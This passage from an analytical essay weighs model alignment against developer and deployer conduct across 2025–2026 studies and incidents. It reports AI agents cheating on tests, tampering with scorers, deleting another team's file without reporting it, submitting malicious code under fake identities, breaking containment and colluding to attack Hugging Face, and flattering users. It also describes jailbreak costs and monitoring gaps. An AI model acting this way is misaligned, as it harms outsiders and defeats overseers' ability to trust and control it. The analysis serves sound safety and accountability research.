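Companies can also train a model on whatever their customers reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated readers, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winners. In one variant, they also trained it to predict what the readers thought.

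Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harmful content. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with the readers' thoughts.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
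| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in a post | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in a post | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models behaved worse in nine of the ten comparisons, although El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts. Disinformation fell in Llama's posts.

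The link between winning and lying is also looser than the title suggests. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on the winning sales pitches, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the model beat its untrained version in only 50.08% of comparisons, so the company would have got more deception and almost no extra sales. Llama's gains were larger, and real people confirmed them, choosing the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

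El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change might come from further training of any kind, not from competition. The experiment still shows how a commercial decision can change a model's alignment. The model's instructions stayed the same, but its behaviour got worse because someone chose to reward it for pleasing an audience.

The change can spread well beyond what the developer trained. When Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow, unsafe material, such as the insecure code mentioned earlier, the models began to behave harmfully or deceptively on other subjects. Cheating may spread similarly. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious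 ways.

A careful developer can reduce such side effects, but the model may lose some performance. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which a technique that keeps a model close to its original behaviour made it less misaligned but also worse at its task. The developer again decides how much performance to give up. However, Betley's experiment did not require anyone to want a malicious model, so good intentions would not have been enough to avoid one.

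### One agent or a team

A deployer can change a model's behaviour without changing the model, by organising the work differently. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model in *Aligning AI Teams*. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, no program could meet both targets. Staying within budget meant treating at most 14 patients, which would miss at least half of the cases. Reaching 95% meant catching at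 least 27 cases, which would raise the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The program's results therefore show which target the agents gave up.

The single agent had the whole job, while in the team a manager agent split it among eight coding agents that could not communicate with one another. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent did, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

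The pattern changed when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A deployer could not have predicted either result by testing one agent, or by testing a team on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team did, but controlling for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points.

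This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the behaviours were not assigned at random. The language model that identified them in the agents' records also knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's code made little difference, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat partially helped some models. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any file, worked better. It raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Adding a safety document from the manager increased the improvement to 32 points and made it more consistent across models. In ten further tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals,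 an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on Opus 4.1.

The safety lead had a duty and the power to carry it out but faced no consequences for failing, so by Bovens's definition it was responsible but not accountable. DeBardeleben's worry that consequences never reach the model may therefore matter less for problems of this kind, where no agent was pursuing a bad outcome and each kept to its own assignment. The result would be harder to extend to an agent that was trying to deceive its deployer.

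All five models come from one developer, and an Anthropic fellowship programme supported the work. The benchmark is also debatable, because it treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. Even so, a deployer that kept the same model and changed only how the work was divided could miss more than half of the cases a single agent would have caught, or almost none, depending on the model.

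### Different models on the same tasks

*Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, tests different models on the same tasks. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

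The test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

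On these tasks, a deployer would eliminate nearly all of the cheating just by switching from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra. Choosing between the best models matters much less, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 differ by only 3.3 points.

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, so the developer matters. But Google's models cheated at rates from 8% to 63%, a wider range than the gap between most companies. Comparing company ratings with cheating rates can therefore mislead, because a single rating covers all of a company's models.

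The order also changes between tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published cheating rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4–14.1% of runs and the two Anthropic models in 7.8–9.1%. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI tested earlier models on different tasks, so the two tests don't contradict each other, but neither measures a model's general cheating rate. AISI attributed cheating largely to how developers train their models, including for alignment, and not only to how capable the models are.

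FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how well developers protect their models against misuse. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get past each one's safeguards reliably. It counted an attack as reliable if the model helped with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

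| Model | Estimated cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 |

The figures for the two strongest models are estimated minimums, because FAR.AI found no reliable way past either model. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker, so an expert could probably do better against any of the four models.

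FAR.AI concludes that weak security is "a choice", because every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. This is stronger evidence about developer conduct than a high cheating rate. A company whose model cheats may have tried hard to prevent it and failed, but a company that leaves out a defence that works elsewhere has less excuse. The comparison is weaker evidence about alignment, because the safeguards FAR.AI tested include both training the model to refuse and external filters and monitors. Claude Fable 5 might be better at refusing than Grok 4.5, or it might only have better external safeguards.

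An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If Anthropic and OpenAI doubled the cost of getting past their safeguards, someone willing to use Grok 4.5 would still spend only $58. For this kind of misuse, the average developer's conduct may matter less than the worst developer's.

### Replaying a real incident

AISI's own testing went wrong a week after it published those cheating rates. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run several models on a cybersecurity challenge, 122 times in total. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In ten runs, AI agents had gone beyond the challenge and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not, and AISI found no evidence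 of real-world harm.

AISI was in effect the deployer, and it had chosen risky conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was deliberately on, as was standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses for its generally released models were off. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes AISI's acknowledgement that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

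The model mattered too. Under the same permissive conditions, Mythos 5 crossed the line in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 79 runs (about 1%) for the other models combined.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to see what would have stopped it. The replays had no internet access, and a simulator produced the responses that real websites would have given. In long tasks like this one, a summary replaces the record of the model's earlier work. The researchers stopped just before the attack, edited the summary and let Mythos 5 continue.

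The researchers first added facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it went back to the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

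Järviniemi and colleagues rightly stress that 3 failures in 25 runs is too many for a direct order. The other 22 runs also matter, because they show that one clear prohibition worked where 16 facts about the victim had not. With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%, so a deployer would have good reason to write the prohibition but not to rely on it. Deployers would also normally put it in the main instructions, where it might work better or worse.

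Asking a model how it would behave can be misleading. In the replays, six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued the attack in situations where, when questioned, they said it would hurt someone. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than the others for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All of the invalid reasons identified by Järviniemi and colleagues supported continuing the task. The researchers suspect that training that favours finishing tasks is responsible, but they do not have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

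#### The same scenarios with eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 simulated challenges that tempted them to make similar attacks on outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Developer | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
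| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

In simulations, the rate of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks by Anthropic's models fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over three models. According to *AISI's GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found a higher rate than in the two earlier models. A comparison of the two companies based on their latest models would therefore have depended on the month it was made.

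A low rate does not always mean a well-aligned model. GPT-5.5 gave up mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, and seldom because it judged the attack wrong. A more capable model with the same dispositions might have gone through with it. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why OpenAI's rate rose.

Models may also behave well because they suspect that their alignment is being tested. This possibility came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of later Anthropic models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why those later models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from better awareness of being tested, and only better training would help a deployer. GPT-6 Astra's 32% might not carry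 over to a real network, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Neither set of replays varied AISI's own decisions, but it is fairly obvious that Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without internet access. Either a better model or a closed network would have protected the maintainer, so the faults overlapped, as they did at the bank. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm regardless of how models behave.

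### What each design isolates

Changing only the model in a study changes several things at once. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ in their training data, their capability, the behaviour their developers rewarded, and how long those developers spent fixing problems before release. Any difference in their results reflects the combined effect of all these factors. A deployer can use the comparison to decide which model to buy, but it doesn't show a regulator whether the developer of the worse model was careless, unlucky or short of money.

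| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues, die-roll studies with a simple program | How people gave instructions | The task and its rewards | The designer's choice of interface and the user's choice to cheat |
| El and Zou | What training rewarded | The original model and its instructions | Competition and the effects of any further training |
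| Srinivasan and colleagues | The team's structure, and the model | The task and the developer | The models' alignment and their capability |
| Gray Swan | The model | The tasks | Everything that the developers did differently |
| FAR.AI | The model and its safeguards | The attacks | Refusal training and external protections |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, edited summaries | The facts and orders given to the model | The model and the task | What the model inferred and whether it suspected a test |

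The largest number in each row depends on which models or interfaces were tested, so comparing those numbers doesn't show which factor matters more. Gray Swan's models differ by 62 points partly because the list includes some very bad ones, and Köbis's interfaces differ by 60 partly because the dial makes cheating so easy. The order could reverse with a narrower choice of models or a wider choice of interfaces, as it did in the example of the farmers and their yellow-legged chickens.

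#### Crossing models with deployer policies

A crossed experiment would test every model under every policy. It could show how much the model matters under each policy, how much the policy matters for each model, and whether one can make up for the other.

Some studies come close. Srinivasan and colleagues crossed five models with many team structures, and Köbis and colleagues crossed four models with six warnings. The widest study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. The instructions ranged from no mention of cheating to a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the first to 8.5% under the last. But it rose in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system.

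The average result is strong evidence that instructions matter. The results for individual models are much weaker evidence, because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions. A different outcome in a single run would change a model's rate by over four percentage points, so some of the four increases may be due to chance.

These studies also use a thin version of deployer conduct. A bank does more than write a sentence telling its assistant to behave. It decides what the assistant can access, who reviews its actions, and whether it rewards its managers for speed or for avoiding losses. A fuller experiment would need at least the following:

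- **Models that differ only in alignment.** Several developers would each supply two versions of the same model, one with its usual alignment training and one with less. Comparing the two versions would show the effect of alignment, and comparing developers would show how much else differs between them.
- **Safeguards that researchers can switch on and off.** Otherwise a well-guarded model could pass for a well-aligned one, as in FAR.AI's comparison.
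- **Realistic deployer policies.** These could range from full access with no oversight to narrow permissions with a human reviewer. Some groups of real managers should also configure the system themselves, with bonuses that researchers assign at random, since incentives are part of conduct.
- **Separate counts of attempts and harm.** Cutting off the internet would not have changed how often Mythos 5 tried to attack, but it would have prevented any harm to outsiders. A study that counted only attempts would miss most of what such a policy achieves.
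- **Costs for each change.** Without them, the results could not show where the next unit of money would do the most good.

With one developer, one deployer, and each factor either good or bad, this would fill in the bank's table of eight combinations with measured numbers. Three developers with two versions each and four policies would need 24 combinations, or 48 if each were tested with the safeguards on and off.

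The experiment has to be large because failures are rare. To distinguish a failure rate of 8% from one of 4%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 550 runs of each combination, or roughly 26,000 for all 48. Finding out whether a policy helps one model four points more than another takes about twice as many runs. Automated runs on this scale are feasible, but human reviewers and managers would be expensive, so researchers would probably have to test them on only a few of the combinations. Developers of closed models would also have to provide versions with weakened alignment training, because outsiders cannot produce these on their own.

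## Investigations of single cases

Experiments leave out much of what goes on inside a company, such as the alert that someone dismisses or the manager who never hears about a problem. Investigators of a real incident can examine these details and ask, for each decision, whether the incident would have happened without it, though they usually cannot rerun the event to check.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

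#### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but containment failed and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

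*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and Greenblatt works for the safety research group Redwood Research. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

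The attack arose partly because many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. The flaw they specify does not give an attacker enough to work with. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks. But they had read ExploitGym's published paper, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their work and fail them for cheating.

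According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were worried about, and they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

#### What people at OpenAI decided

OpenAI ran the tests without several protections it uses in its customer products, including filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. This table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

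| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | They advised that there was no need to stop the test |
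| 5 July | Heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal system | The security team opened an incident, took the system offline and removed the agents' access |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses had been fixed | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged strange activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
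| 21 July | OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach a day earlier | It told the public |

The on-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who took charge eight days later did not know it existed. OpenAI also discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach partly by luck. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' attacks on OpenAI itself, and those attacks had played no part in the breach. Two days earlier, after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI had contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were safe.

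#### Would a better model have prevented it?

Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the attack: cheating to earn rewards, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The attack would almost certainly not have happened if the models had not behaved in these ways.

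Some agents found the message board and refused to join in. One wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical". Since nearly all the agents ran on the same model, these refusals show that the model could recognise the problem but did not reliably act on it. Another agent paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

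Investigators need this kind of detail because it affects the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* contrasts a confused model with one that is deliberately subverting its developer. A simple filter that holds destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough for the confused model, but the subversive one will find a way around it. The Hugging Face agents fall in between. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, so they were not simply confused, but at least one was very easy to persuade that it had permission.

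The habits came from OpenAI's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. This sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI says it tries to repair broken training tasks, but that the scale of training makes it hard to ensure every task has a legitimate solution.

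Besides leaving the containment weak, missing the May warning may have made the model worse. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that had been in training while an earlier board and unauthorised internet access were available. If someone had halted that training because of the team's observation, the model might have had less practice at this behaviour. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and nobody has tested it, but a management failure could plausibly lead to an alignment failure in this way.

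#### Would better safeguards or decisions have prevented it?

OpenAI provided its own evidence about whether the breach would have happened under different conditions. It built a new test of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also estimated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

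A 100-fold reduction is large, but it may not be enough when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents. If the reduction had applied evenly, about 7 agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. Seven might never have formed an effective team, but a single agent made the first breakthrough, and the others copied it.

The monitoring estimate also calls for some caution because OpenAI tested the system it had after the incident, when it knew what to look for. In addition, an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed the rule so that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

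Omitting some of the protections was easier to justify than omitting others. A filter that blocks hacking would have defeated the purpose of a hacking test, but a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning would not have. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, though it had not extended them to these tests.

The restart on 7 July is the simplest decision to change in hindsight. If OpenAI had waited, the July attack would not have happened, regardless of the model's alignment. But waiting would have had a lasting benefit only if OpenAI had used the time to work out why the message board mattered, add monitoring or retrain the model. Otherwise the same agents would probably have tried something similar a few weeks later.

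OpenAI was both the deployer and the user, so there was no outside party to blame. According to Wijk and colleagues, its researchers told the agents in the prompts to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the prompt, so outsiders can't tell how plainly it ruled out attacks on real companies. The wording might have made a difference, because an explicit ban stopped most attacks in the replays of the AISI incident.

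#### Did the model "go rogue"?

DeBardeleben objects to saying that the system "went rogue." He argues that it kept pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it after the containment failed, and that the phrase suggests the answer is a better-aligned model. He would rather ask how doing well on a benchmark turned into real power over another company's computers, and who was responsible for preventing that.

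In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams accuses OpenAI of "nothing short of negligence". He points out that its security team knew in early July that agents were exploiting an internal system but did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again.

Cotra makes the best case for putting alignment first. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will look just as hard for holes. *The Hugging Face Incident* acknowledges that OpenAI had switched off some guardrails and may have set up its tests badly, but argues that describing the episode as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses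 the point.

DeBardeleben's description of the agents now looks only partly right. They did start from the task OpenAI set, but they had been told which method to use, and they spent much of their effort deceiving the scorer. Some abandoned their own tasks and began gathering access and login details for the group. If an employee behaved like this, saying that she was only following her objective would be a weak excuse.

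His point about accountability still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the agents behaved. "Went rogue" can fairly describe what a model did without establishing who must explain it. OpenAI trained the model, chose the safeguards and restarted the tests, and only OpenAI could have done these things differently.

The conduct account better explains what caused this incident. OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack, in late May, on 27 June and in the first week of July, and monitoring would have given it another. Acting properly on any one of them might have been enough. None required a scientific advance, whereas nobody yet knows how to train a capable model that never cheats. Cotra's argument is about future incidents, since each of these chances depended on people being able to detect and contain the agents, which will become harder if the agents improve faster than the containment.

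### Who investigates, and on whose terms

OpenAI investigated itself, with outside advisers. Its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation, according to Fortune (2026). The company's admissions about missed warnings are fairly credible because they make it look bad, but OpenAI decided which parts of its conduct to describe.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could describe the scope and terms of their work freely, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't public. They report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. These terms seem better than some earlier ones, such as the nondisclosure agreement that required METR (2025) to submit its post to OpenAI for approval when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests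 of an open-weight model.

They also acknowledge that if they were too harsh, AI companies might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write that this concern affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their findings.

The scope of the investigation matters even more for comparing conduct with alignment. According to Redwood Research, the agreement covered seven questions, mainly about which models were involved, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned, cooperated and hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed. The safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's own response were out of scope. The outside report therefore contains far more about the agents than about the people in charge of them, and someone who read only that report could easily conclude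 that the incident was mostly about alignment.

More access improved the findings. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected because they showed signs of the intrusion. It later added nearly 1,200 that covered almost every agent on the main message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. However, they could not run the research model. There was also too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it misled them but could not rule this out.

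According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that a full investigation would require, among other things, running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators received most of the relevant transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the main model, and the training data was outside their remit.

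Public officials can demand documents that METR could only request. Alabama, California and Delaware have all subpoenaed OpenAI. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware issued its subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California wants more detail on the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Senators from both parties have also demanded information, according to the Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

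These officials don't depend on OpenAI for access, but they aren't necessarily neutral. The office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) referred to OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" when it announced its subpoena, before it had seen the documents it was asking for.

### A self-driving car and its operator

The United States has a more settled way of investigating transport accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, can compel evidence. It investigates to find causes and recommend changes, and leaves punishment to others.

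In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report covers the car, the company and the car's operator. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been watching a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

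Uber was both developer and deployer. It had recently reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, to keep it from interfering with Uber's own system.

Volvo simulated the crash with the car's built-in braking system turned on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with improved software and found that the car would have started braking about four seconds earlier. Better software, the built-in braking system, or an attentive operator would probably have saved her.

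The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Someone coding the accident for a database could cite the report to support either "operator" or "organisation".

Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They did charge Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault for neglecting her duty, but the outcome closely resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, and had done little to check that she was watching.

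### A flattering model and a permissive one

Some harmful behaviour is popular with a model's users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update.

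The fault was in the model's behaviour, but every step leading to it was a decision about training or release. Without the ratings in training, the flattery would probably have been milder. If OpenAI had listened to its testers, it would not have released the flattering version. The users did nothing wrong by clicking on answers they liked. El and Zou's experiment with simulated audiences shows a similar process under controlled conditions.

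In this case OpenAI apparently didn't want the behaviour it had rewarded. The sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, are harder to explain as an accident. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in little or no clothing. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

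The users who made these requests were responsible for misuse, but xAI had made it unusually easy. It had promoted a "spicy" setting for sexual content, and it let people edit a stranger's photograph with a short public message. In January 2026, X restricted image generation to paying customers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters later found that Grok still produced some of these images, even when they told it that the person had not agreed. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request.

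That comparison is useful evidence about the developer. The technology to refuse such requests existed, and using it would have inconvenienced few legitimate users, but xAI chose more permissive rules than its competitors. Whether one calls the result a misaligned model or a bad product, the company could have prevented much of the harm by changing a setting or withdrawing a feature.

### Use that the developer could not see

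Investigators sometimes cannot answer the but-for question because nobody outside an organisation knows what happened. In early 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude during its strikes on Iran, including to assess intelligence and help identify targets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used it.

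There is no public evidence that Claude misbehaved. If it accurately summarised intelligence for an officer who asked it to, it was aligned with its user. Whether that was good depends on what the officer did with the summary. As the deployer, the military decided what Claude could see, how much staff relied on its answers and who approved each strike.

Anthropic made its relevant decisions earlier. It agreed to supply the military, and it sought to rule out the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Such limits can influence a deployer that wants to respect them, but a developer that cannot see how its model is being used cannot check whether the deployer complies. This is a more serious version of the knowledge gap between developers and deployers that Reed and colleagues describe.

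In a military operation, most of the logs and documentation that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to see would be secret. An investigator might therefore need legal authority over the armed forces to find out whether Claude had affected a decision. Only after that could anyone ask whether a different model or rule would have changed the outcome.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

A case in which nothing went wrong can show how alignment and conduct work together. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

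OpenAI had already delayed another model called Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework required stronger protections for a model that dangerous, however well it behaved. The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, concerned the model's behaviour.

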